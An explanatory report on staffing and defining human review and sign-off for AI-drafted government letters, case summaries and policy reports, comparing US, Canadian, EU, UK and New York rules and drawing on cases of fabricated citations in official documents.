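# Human review capacity for AI-drafted government documents

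## Why checking becomes the scarce step when AI writes the drafts

In human review of AI-drafted documents, a public official reads, corrects and approves a text that an AI system wrote before a government body sends it out or acts on it. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that produce text in response to a written instruction called a prompt. Officials in many countries now use them to write letters, summarize files and prepare reports, and many governments require a person to approve the result. This review takes time from people who know the subject well enough to notice a mistake.

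An *AI-drafted document* is any official text, such as a letter, summary, report, decision or rule, for which an AI system wrote all or most of the first version. *Sign-off* is the recorded approval a named official must give before anyone may issue the document or act on it. The *reviewer* is the trained person who checks the draft. The reviewer sometimes signs too, but often a more senior official signs, relying on the reviewer's work.

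### Three documents, and the path of one of them

In a decision letter, an office tells an applicant whether they will get a benefit, a permit or a place to live, and why. These letters are short, and the mistakes that matter are specific, such as a wrong date, an income figure from another year, or a rule that does not apply to the applicant's household.

A summary of a case file usually stays inside the office. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, has a tool that condenses the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide the claims. A fact missing from such a summary can do as much harm as a false one, and it is harder to spot because nothing on the page shows that it was left out.

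A policy report's argument rests on figures and references, and citing a source means claiming that it exists and supports the sentence. AI systems sometimes invent references. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases in which AI errors of this general kind embarrassed governments.

In an invented but ordinary case, a caseworker in a city's housing office reads an application and concludes that the household earns too much to qualify. The caseworker gives an AI system the file and the ground of refusal, and asks for a letter in the office's standard form. Within a minute the system returns a page and a half. A reviewer, in this office an experienced colleague from the same team, compares the income in the letter with the payslips, looks up the limit that applied on the date of the application and recalculates the appeal deadline. The reviewer also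 notices that the draft doesn't mention a disabled child, for whom the rules allow a higher limit, and sends the letter back. The caseworker recalculates and finds that the household still earns too much. The reviewer then passes a corrected version to the team manager, who has the legal authority to refuse the application and signs the letter.

The AI system wrote the draft, the colleague checked it and the manager signed it. In many offices the caseworker would also check the draft, which is cheaper but means that nobody in the chain comes to it fresh.

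### Why governments want a person's signature at all

The manager's signature on that letter matters because the household may want to respond to the refusal. A state generally owes reasons to a person it refuses, and those reasons are useful only if the office acted on them. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision, so a well-written letter is poor evidence that anyone weighed the case. An official who approves the letter adopts its reasons as the office's own and has to answer questions about them.

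Legal responsibility works similarly. A court can order a public body to decide again, an auditor can question the official who approved a payment, and an employer can discipline an official who approved one carelessly. None of them has a comparable way to hold a model responsible. This is partly why some laws require a person to be involved.

Somebody also needs the power to correct the document, both before it goes out and if the citizen objects. Citizens may get no chance to object to internal documents. According to a legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools, reported by EIN, a British information service on immigration law, applicants apparently do not see the AI output or learn that officials used AI. If that is right, an applicant cannot point out that a summary left out a brother's arrest, and only an official who goes back to the transcript can catch the omission.

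### How widely officials use AI to draft

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 11 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). The agencies listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text, grew much faster, from 32 to 282. Most of these were support work such as improving written communication, according to BABL AI's summary of the audit, *Federal Agencies Rapidly Expand Generative AI Use Despite Persistent Challenges, GAO Finds* (2025). The count excludes the Department of Defense, which does not have to publish an inventory.

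In the New Zealand government's 2026 survey, agencies reported 167 AI uses in operation, three times the previous count, according to Digital.govt.nz, the government's site on digital public services. Agencies averaged about nine uses each across all stages of development. The evidence for Europe is less numerical, but the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research body, describes administrations as increasingly experimenting with generative AI, including to draft documents.

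Surveys of officials give higher numbers. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) presents a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Over 70% used AI, and only 18% thought that governments were using it effectively. Google sponsored the work, and the 70% figure covers all AI use, so it is best read as an upper bound on use for drafting. Many officials do seem to begin with drafting. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, found that the first wave of adoption centred on drafting and editing written communication and documents. Gallup, the polling company, includes routine communications and summaries of long documents among its examples for managers bringing AI into everyday work.

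How much time officials save is less clear. In the UK civil service's 2025 staff survey, a quarter of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. The share was 57% in the science and technology department but about 22% in the tax authority and the benefits department, which send very large numbers of letters. The article attributes the difference to access to tools, digital skill and the nature of the work. Many more respondents, 76%, thought AI was likely to change how they do their current job within five years, according to Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025*. In the Hoover Institution's US figures, about 7% of civil service respondents reported saving at least two hours a day.

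None of these figures measures the number of documents. An inventory records one "use case" whether the tool produces ten letters a year or a million, and a survey records that an official used AI but not how many drafts resulted. Anyone staffing a review requirement will need to count the drafts locally.

### How often the models guess

If the drafts were nearly always right, a light check might do. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures factual recall in fields that include law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or declined to answer. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers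 were false.

Rates vary very widely among leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

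A model that guesses often can still know more than one that guesses less. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, gets about 65 questions in 100 right and 17 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. An office that must check every answer might reasonably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it gets fewer right, because a wrong answer looks just like a right one until somebody looks it up.

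These rates do not apply directly to government drafts, because the test measures what a model recalls, whereas a letter or case summary draws on a file that the official supplies. The test is closer to a policy report whose references come from the model's memory. Newer versions do not always need less checking, either. On a separate test of software questions, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor and was more likely to omit key facts, a fault that is hard to spot in a case summary.

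### Drafting speeds up more than checking does

When an official writes a letter, much of the checking happens along the way, because the official has to find the household's income and look up the rule to state them. When an AI system drafts the letter, somebody has to do that reading separately, for a text they didn't write. The time needed for a proper check therefore may not fall as much as drafting time, and in some offices it may even rise.

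The Home Office's asylum pilots, which ran between May and December 2024, give a rough idea of how much reading remains when AI writes the summary. The ministry's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared 334 logged cases in which officials had AI summaries with 95 in which they did not. Officials with summaries reviewed the interview transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. Those figures imply about 72 minutes a case without the tool and about 49 with it, so about two-thirds of the reading time remained. Some officials reported hardly any saving, because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript the information came from.

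The 23 minutes also leave out some labour. Before any official saw a summary, technical specialists read all of them and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office published no figure for the hours this took. A sample check found decisions of similar quality in both groups, which is reassuring, but the specialists had already removed the bad summaries. Of the 26 officials who answered the survey after the first phase, 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. All of these findings are indicative at best, because the officials logged their own times and the ministry chose the two offices for their availability.

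The tool went into operation in April 2026. Asked how the ministry would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Alex Norris, the responsible minister, told Parliament that month that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). He also cited regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and feedback arrangements still in preparation, but mentioned no specialist who reads each summary first. If the pilot's 9% defect rate held, about ninety of every thousand summaries would be defective, and the reading duty would be the main protection against them.

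That duty is fairly concrete, but many others are looser. GAO's strategy for its own use of AI requires that AI-generated content behind its audit work be "human-reviewed before use" and grounded in verifiable source material. The grounding requirement gives a reviewer something definite to look for, but "human-reviewed before use" does not, on its own, set an amount of checking. An official could comply by spending two hours tracing each figure to its source or by skimming the page between meetings.

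The *review load* is the number of drafts that need checking in a given period, multiplied by the time a proper check takes. *Review capacity* is the hours of qualified checking time available in that period, and the *coverage ratio* is capacity divided by load. Suppose the housing office's drafts need 100 hours of proper checking a week and its reviewers have 60. The coverage ratio is then 0.6, so either four in ten drafts go unchecked or every draft gets a little over half the attention it needs. Under a rule that requires only "human review", the office will tend to check everything less thoroughly, because each letter still gets its signature and nobody outside can see the difference. A *workload limit*, a fixed maximum number of items that one reviewer may check in a day or month, prevents this. Drafts over the limit wait in a queue, which makes the shortage visible.

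Faster drafting does not always increase the number of documents to check. The number of refusal letters a housing office sends depends on how many people apply, and a better writing tool does not bring in more applicants. But an office with a backlog can clear it faster, and managers who see drafting time fall may move staff elsewhere, which leaves fewer people to check the letters. Policy reports have no similar limit, since a department can commission as many as it likes.

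### When the reviewer's judgement weakens

Sixty hours of review capacity count in full only if the reviewers can still find mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. In the housing office, a reviewer could approve the wrong income with the right payslip open on the screen, or overlook a disabled child because the draft did not mention one. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that used to give people practice. A caseworker who has never written a refusal letter from the case file alone may have little sense of what such letters tend to leave out.

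An office can measure both problems. *Unaided detection* is the share of errors that a reviewer finds without help from an AI system. Managers can test reviewers during ordinary work by planting a *seeded error*, a known mistake, in a draft. They can also set a *practice minimum*, the amount of recent work that reviewers must have done without AI to stay qualified. *Re-review* is a second, independent check of a sample of documents that officials have already signed off, and it can reveal kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant. The Home Office pilots included a similar sample check, but it covered the quality of the asylum decisions rather than the accuracy of the summaries.

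## Which documents need a trained person's sign-off

A housing office with 60 hours of reviewers' time and 100 hours of drafts to check has to decide which drafts need the full check. Existing rules help only in part, because they focus on AI systems and the decisions officials make with them, and one system may write both refusal letters and staff meeting minutes. The office therefore has to turn the rules into a way of sorting its own documents.

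Three levels of review are enough for most offices. Under full sign-off, a trained reviewer compares the draft with its sources before a named official approves it. In a lighter check, the official who asked for the draft reads it and confirms the facts that a reader would act on. Other drafts, such as notes for the author's own use, need no formal check. A document should get full sign-off if it makes or explains a decision about a particular person, if an official will rely on it to decide a case, or if a mistake would harm a reader in a way that a corrected copy could not undo. Rules in the United States, Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and New York State support these tests to different degrees and differ on some cases.

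### The American test: what the decision rests on

US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It defines an AI use as "high-impact" when the output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, a person's rights, safety, or access to housing, jobs or critical government services.

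OMB presumes that certain uses meet this test, including deciding requests for critical federal benefits, such as access to public housing, and translation when the reply is legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency decision. An official who thinks a presumed use doesn't meet the test must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

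Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training, human oversight, a route of appeal and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Training and oversight matter most for reviewers. Agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI", specific to the system in use, and "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". OMB leaves each agency to decide how often "periodic" is and what counts as "suitable", and the memorandum gives no figure that an auditor could use to judge whether a quick review was enough.

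Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This duty applies only to the AI tool, so a benefits office that switches off its drafting system must still send every applicant a letter and needs staff who can write them.

A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice such as human oversight after a written risk assessment, if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with a long backlog and few reviewers could plausibly argue that human oversight is such an impediment. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

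Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer has certified them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. OMB does not give a number for "limited". The exemption is a poor fit for AI-drafted letters because a wrong refusal does the same harm in a pilot as in ordinary service. In its asylum pilots, the Home Office instead had specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. Checking every document also takes the least work while there are few of them.

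Most of the argument about M-25-21 concerns the words "principal basis". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, interprets them in detail in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). In OPM's view, AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the text, because the official's own review supplies the justification. Under this reading, an AI-drafted job announcement is normally not high-impact, but if the official adopts it "without substantive, documented review", the hiring agency should treat the use as high-impact. The same applies to summaries of applications when officials "ratify AI outputs without independent review of the underlying record", and to rejections in which the official's recorded reason merely repeats the AI's.

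These are OPM's views on hiring, developed in consultation with OMB, and not official OMB determinations. The reasoning is still useful for benefit letters because it makes the legal category depend on what reviewers do. If an office with a coverage ratio of 0.6 copes by skimming, its ordinary drafting tool may become high-impact under OPM's reasoning, even though the software hasn't changed. OPM's model wording covers this case by having the agency revisit its determination if audits show that the review controls "are not functioning as documented".

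However, the training duty is one of the minimum practices, which apply only to high-impact uses, so an agency that relies on careful review to stay out of that category also avoids the duty to train its reviewers. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports a related worry from Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. AI can summarise a job candidate and recommend for or against them, which will probably weigh heavily on the outcome, and the agency may still owe none of the safeguards. Anex-Ries noted that agencies have often concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it does not make the decision itself.

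FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory and differed substantially in how many they classed as high-impact. Some of that variation must reflect the different work agencies do, and some probably reflects how they interpret "high-impact."

M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10, and OPM still treated M-25-21 as the controlling text in August 2026. OMB's newer *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers the contracts under which agencies buy language models. A presidential order of September 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but does not require them to reissue older documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence"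 Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). A search for an agency's current review policy may therefore need both terms.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019 and has revised several times, covers federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement in an administrative decision. Before launching a system, a department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score puts the system at one of four levels based on the consequences of the decision. The effects on people range from small, "reversible and brief" at level I to very serious and irreversible at level IV.

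A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Staff must complete training courses at level III. At level IV they must repeat the courses periodically, and the department must have a way to verify that they took them.

Reversibility is the most useful idea here for an office sorting its own documents, because a caseworker can usually judge it without a lawyer. A wrong room number in a reminder is a nuisance for an afternoon, but a family that misses an appeal deadline may not get another chance. The grading has two weaknesses. It scores a whole system, so a tool that writes both reminders and refusals gets a single level, and the department that wants the tool also answers the questionnaire.

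### The European list, and when it applies

The EU's AI Act identifies high-risk uses mainly through a list in Annex III. The list, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that public authorities use "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services" or to grant, reduce or revoke them. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a "narrow procedural task" or improves the result of work that a person has already completed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). Under European Commission guidance, a tool that only recommends which office should assess an application falls outside the benefits category. The Commission's fuller guidance, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026),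 was still a draft in May 2026.

Article 14 governs human oversight, mostly through design. The maker of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This is a modest requirement, since a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still defer to the draft.

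Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Of these terms, "support" comes closest to covering staffing, and a reviewer with two hundred letters to clear by Friday could fairly say they lacked it. But the next paragraph of the article preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities", so the Act leaves the number of reviewers to the deployer.

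None of this binds a benefits office yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. The rules now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, a date the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline confirms. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the missing standards, so offices should not count on another extension. Systems already in service before 2 December 2027 generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems are treated separately, and the original Act gave them until August 2030.

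In the meantime, a weaker duty applies to all AI. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not bring each person to a sufficient level, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). An office could probably meet this duty with a general AI course that does not cover refusal letters.

### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK and New York

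Under UK data protection law, the safeguards a person gets depend on how far humans are involved in a decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it, let them make representations and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask.

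The UK data protection regulator's guidance says that for human review to be meaningful, reviewers need the authority and competence to depart from the machine's recommendation, and should weigh it against other information instead of applying it routinely. If they nearly always agree with it and cannot show that they assessed the cases, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. OPM reaches a similar position through different reasoning, and both positions give an office a reason to keep evidence of what its reviewers changed.

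New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) came closest to describing the reviewer. As signed in December 2024, it allowed state agencies to use automated decision-making for public benefits, or where it materially affects people's rights, safety or welfare, only with continuing "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or change its decisions. A 2025 amendment dealt with the disclosure of automated hiring tools and an inventory of the state's AI systems. The original review clause may not survive in the current State Technology Law, so it is worth checking before relying on it.

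### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Who must review | Training | Number for time or staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Not specified; oversight must be "suitable" | "Sufficient and periodic", specific to the system | None |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Score on an impact questionnaire, levels I to IV | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Courses at level III; recurring and verified at level IV | None |
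| EU, AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 for Annex III) | Use appears in Annex III and no exemption applies | People with competence, training and authority | Required, content left open | Two people, for remote biometric identification only |
| UK, data protection law | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person able to change the outcome, on request | Guidance expects competence | None |
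| New York, LOADinG Act as signed in 2024 | Automated decisions on benefits, rights, safety or welfare | People who understand the system and can alter its decisions | Training on the system | None |

The EU's two-person rule is the only one in these texts that sets a staffing number. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the authority may not act until at least two competent people have separately confirmed the match. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. None of the texts sets a minimum review time per document, a daily limit per reviewer or a ratio of reviewers to drafts.

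M-25-21 alone covers robots, medical devices, hiring and translation, so a single required figure would make little sense. Without one, a coverage ratio of 0.6 breaks no explicit rule in the table. An office that wants a minimum has to set its own, and the requirement for "suitable" oversight or "necessary support" is a reasonable legal basis for it. An auditor can then ask for the figure and the evidence behind it, and can treat a missing figure as a finding.

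If the housing office applied the two-person rule to every draft, its review load would double to 200 hours and its coverage ratio would fall to 0.3. The rule makes more sense for a narrow group of letters, such as those that end a tenancy.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Every rule in the table assumes that a person with the right training and authority will catch the machine's errors. Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar of government algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green makes two objections to all three kinds.

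One objection to policies that require human review is that people cannot do it well. In the research Green reviews, people defer to automated advice when it is wrong, override it when it is right, and struggle to tell the difference. If that is generally true, requiring a reviewer with more authority does little good, because authority does not help them judge the advice.

The other objection is political. A promise of human oversight makes a bad tool easier to adopt, because agencies and vendors can answer doubts about its accuracy by saying that a person always has the last word. When something goes wrong, the official who clicked "approve" gets the blame, despite not having chosen the tool, the deadline or the number of reviewers. The exemption in M-25-21 is open to this objection because an agency can cite its reviewers as the reason the safeguards need not apply.

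Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which moves the burden from the reviewer to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the same shift for Europe.

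Some of these safeguards already exist in a weak form. M-25-21 requires testing, an impact assessment reviewed by someone outside the development team, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, European public authorities will have to comply with registration duties for high-risk systems. Neither scheme gives the public a vote before a tool goes live or explicitly requires an agency to show that its reviewers find errors.

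The best reply to Green is that checking a letter differs from second-guessing a forecast. Much of the evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and the person overseeing one usually has nothing to check it against at the time. The reviewer in the housing office has the payslips, so a competent person with enough time can show during the review that an income figure is wrong. This only partly answers the first objection, because it doesn't apply to a reviewer who lacks the time and is weaker for omissions.

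Institutional approval of a drafting tool also does not replace review of its documents. A legislature might approve a tool after thorough debate, and the tool could still put the wrong appeal deadline in one letter in fifty. Elected bodies could not carefully examine all 3,600 uses in the US inventory either, so somebody would again have to identify the serious ones.

Green would keep human review but require agencies to prove that it works before they rely on it. This is unusually practical for AI-drafted documents, because an office can plant errors in drafts and measure the share its reviewers find. Publishing that share, along with the office's time per letter, goes a long way toward meeting the first objection. Meeting the second requires someone outside the office with the power to refuse the tool, however good the reviewers are.

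### Sorting three documents

The housing office's refusal letter shows how the outcome could vary if each set of rules applied there. The AI system wrote the letter after the caseworker had found the income too high. In the United States, public housing falls under the presumption, but on OPM's reasoning a documented comparison with the payslips should keep the draft from being a principal basis for the decision. Canada's directive may not cover a tool that only words a decision. In Europe, a drafting tool that does not assess eligibility probably falls outside the benefits category. However, a tool that writes the reasons for a refusal does more than improve finished work, so a cautious lawyer might not want to rely on the exemption. In the UK, the caseworker's own judgement looks like meaningful involvement.

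All of those answers depend on when the caseworker made up their mind, and the letter doesn't show this. A caseworker under pressure might start pasting in the file and asking for "the appropriate letter". The letters would look the same, but the AI system would now be deciding who qualifies. An office that sets the level of review by type of document doesn't have to detect this change, because every refusal gets full sign-off however the caseworker used the tool. Approvals can usually get a lighter check of the amount and dates, except for awards the office might later reclaim, since a family that has to repay money it has already spent may be worse off than one that never got it.

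An internal briefing on waiting times, written for the head of the housing department, triggers none of the five rules because it isn't used to decide anything about an individual. The official who requested it only needs to trace the figures and open every reference. If the briefing concerns a named household whose case the head will decide, it is a case summary, and either a trained reviewer checks it against the file or the head reads the file. The treatment also changes if the department publishes the figures, because other people will then rely on them without access to the sources.

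The type of document is sometimes a poor guide to how much review it needs. If a translated leaflet gives the housing office's opening hours, a quick look by a bilingual colleague is enough, since a mistake might waste someone's bus fare. A translated leaflet on how to appeal may also fall outside the American presumption for translation, because a general leaflet is neither a legally binding reply nor part of an exchange that informs a decision. Translation as such is not on the EU's list either. But a tenant who reads "30 days" where the original has "13" could lose the right to appeal. The passages on deadlines, eligibility and rights therefore need full sign-off from someone who reads both languages and knows the appeal rules. Such people are scarce, but they need to check each version only once, however many copies the office prints.

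## What the sign-off certifies

Once the housing office decides that every refusal letter needs full sign-off, it still has to decide what the manager certifies by signing. If nobody writes this down, the manager may assume that the reviewer checked every figure against the file, while the reviewer believes the job was to read the page for obvious mistakes. They discover the disagreement when a letter turns out to be wrong.

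Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a reviewer releasing AI output should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". This test makes the reviewer responsible for errors but doesn't specify what to check. For low-risk documents, Oregon asks reviewers to scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts, policy references and conclusions. Agencies must write more detailed requirements for higher-risk uses.

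Florida has a more testable rule for court filings. Signers already vouched that they had read the document and had good grounds for it. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), they have also represented since 15 June 2026 that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A judge can test this by looking up the authorities, and can sanction the signer if the representation is false.

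Signers could easily keep the older promise, that they had read the document, without checking anything in it. In *Clerk of the Ct. v. Rangel* (2025), a Florida appeal, a lawyer with no appellate experience hired a paralegal to help draft a brief, then read, finalised and filed it. The lawyer could truthfully have certified reading the brief, even though it cited authorities that do not exist.

An official document needs several more promises of the testable kind. Four documents that went wrong in 2025 and 2026 indicate which ones.

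### Every source exists and supports the sentence

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). News24 then found that at least 6 of the draft's 67 academic citations were fabricated, as The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* reported. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. In September he was promising a new one by March, according to Schutters's *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026), so the fabricated citations delayed the policy by most of a year.

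The fake references looked convincing because they named real journals and real people, though those people had never written on the topics, according to TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026). Exposing them took no special knowledge of AI policy. Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped News24 investigate, looked up three of the references and found that none existed, according to the copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database. At five minutes each, one person could have looked up all 67 references in under six hours.

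Days after Malatsi withdrew the draft, the country's home affairs department suspended two officials over its white paper on immigration, in which News24 had found more than 100 fabricated references. The references were listed at the end, but the text cited none of them. The department argued that its policy was therefore unaffected, according to iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe*. That may be true, but readers take a reference list as a record of what the department consulted. A reviewer who traces each sentence to its source would never reach those entries, so the sign-off also has to cover sources that the document lists but doesn't cite.

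A quick search for the title is not always enough either. In August 2026 a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked a new Department of Health and Human Services policy on grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. In the opinion, *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the judge wrote that the notices inviting applications cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support the claims made, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The judge quoted a declaration from the plaintiffs' side, whose author could not find five of the seven cited articles as cited. Two seemed to be invented. The other three had titles similar to those of real articles in completely different journals, and a hurried reviewer might have accepted them.

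Software can do much of the work of looking up citations, but a person still has to open the cited article and compare it with the sentence that relies on it. That comparison takes longer and usually requires knowing the subject.

### Facts and figures match the record

On 24 October 2025, West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on the safety of big public events, a written report on a coming football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report said Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham United in November 2023, but that match never took place. Cooke (2026), the head of the police inspectorate, reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had told the inspectors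 and a committee of MPs that the force did not use AI for the report.

The invented match did not cause the exclusion of Maccabi's fans. On 16 October the group had already advised cutting their tickets to zero, after an oral briefing that, in Cooke's assessment, contained none of the report's inaccuracies. But the advice drew heavy public criticism, and the group's chair asked for the evidence in writing so that the group could reconsider, which meant the report was supposed to carry a great deal of weight.

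Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report and did not attribute any of them to AI. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed around a 2024 match in Amsterdam. The force's own records gave a figure of about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. The commanders had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. According to the official Dutch reports, which the force had assessed, the one person who ended up in a canal was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group.

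A reviewer who checked the draft against the Dutch reports and the force's own notes could have caught both mistakes. The sign-off should therefore certify that the reviewer compared the facts with a named record. It should also cover the whole document, because a reviewer usually can't tell which sentences the AI system wrote, and people may have made most of the errors in this report.

### The rules fit the case, and nothing that matters is missing

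A real, correctly cited source can still be the wrong one. The American grant notices required projects to let parents review materials and withdraw their children, and cited *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a real Supreme Court decision, as the reason. The judge agreed with the plaintiffs that the department had not explained why a decision about schools should govern programmes that also run outside them. Looking up the case would not have revealed this gap. The housing office could make a similar mistake by quoting a real income limit for single people in a letter to a family of five.

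Omissions are harder still, as a Florida lawyer's petition illustrates. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), before Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, the lawyer submitted a filing full of false citations. The lawyer explained that AI software normally researches and drafts the document, and the lawyer then verifies every citation. The lawyer said this had happened here too, but that the AI's uncorrected first draft had gone to the court by mistake, and submitted what was supposedly the corrected version.

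The judges were not impressed by that version either. It omitted the law, settled since at least 1979, that the court had no power to hear the petition. If the lawyer's account is true, a person had checked every citation in the draft and removed the false ones, and the result was still badly misleading.

A reviewer can honestly certify where they looked, but not that a document omits nothing important. For a refusal letter, they might check the whole application file and the list of exceptions in the housing rules, which would bring up the disabled child that the draft in the housing office's case missed. For other documents, the search has no obvious end. Ascher (2026) points out in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that an agency lawyer can check an AI system's conclusion that a rule agrees with one court decision, but would struggle to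 check that it agrees with all relevant decisions. Ascher advises against using AI output when verifying it takes as much effort as doing the analysis. That would rule out some of the most attractive uses, such as summarising thousands of public comments, unless the agency can test the summaries with less effort.

### Reasons the official can defend

The duty to give reasons requires a public body to explain a decision, so that the people affected can judge whether to challenge it and a court can judge whether it was lawful. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes this duty on EU institutions as part of a right to good administration. English law has no general duty to give reasons, although many statutes require them for particular decisions.

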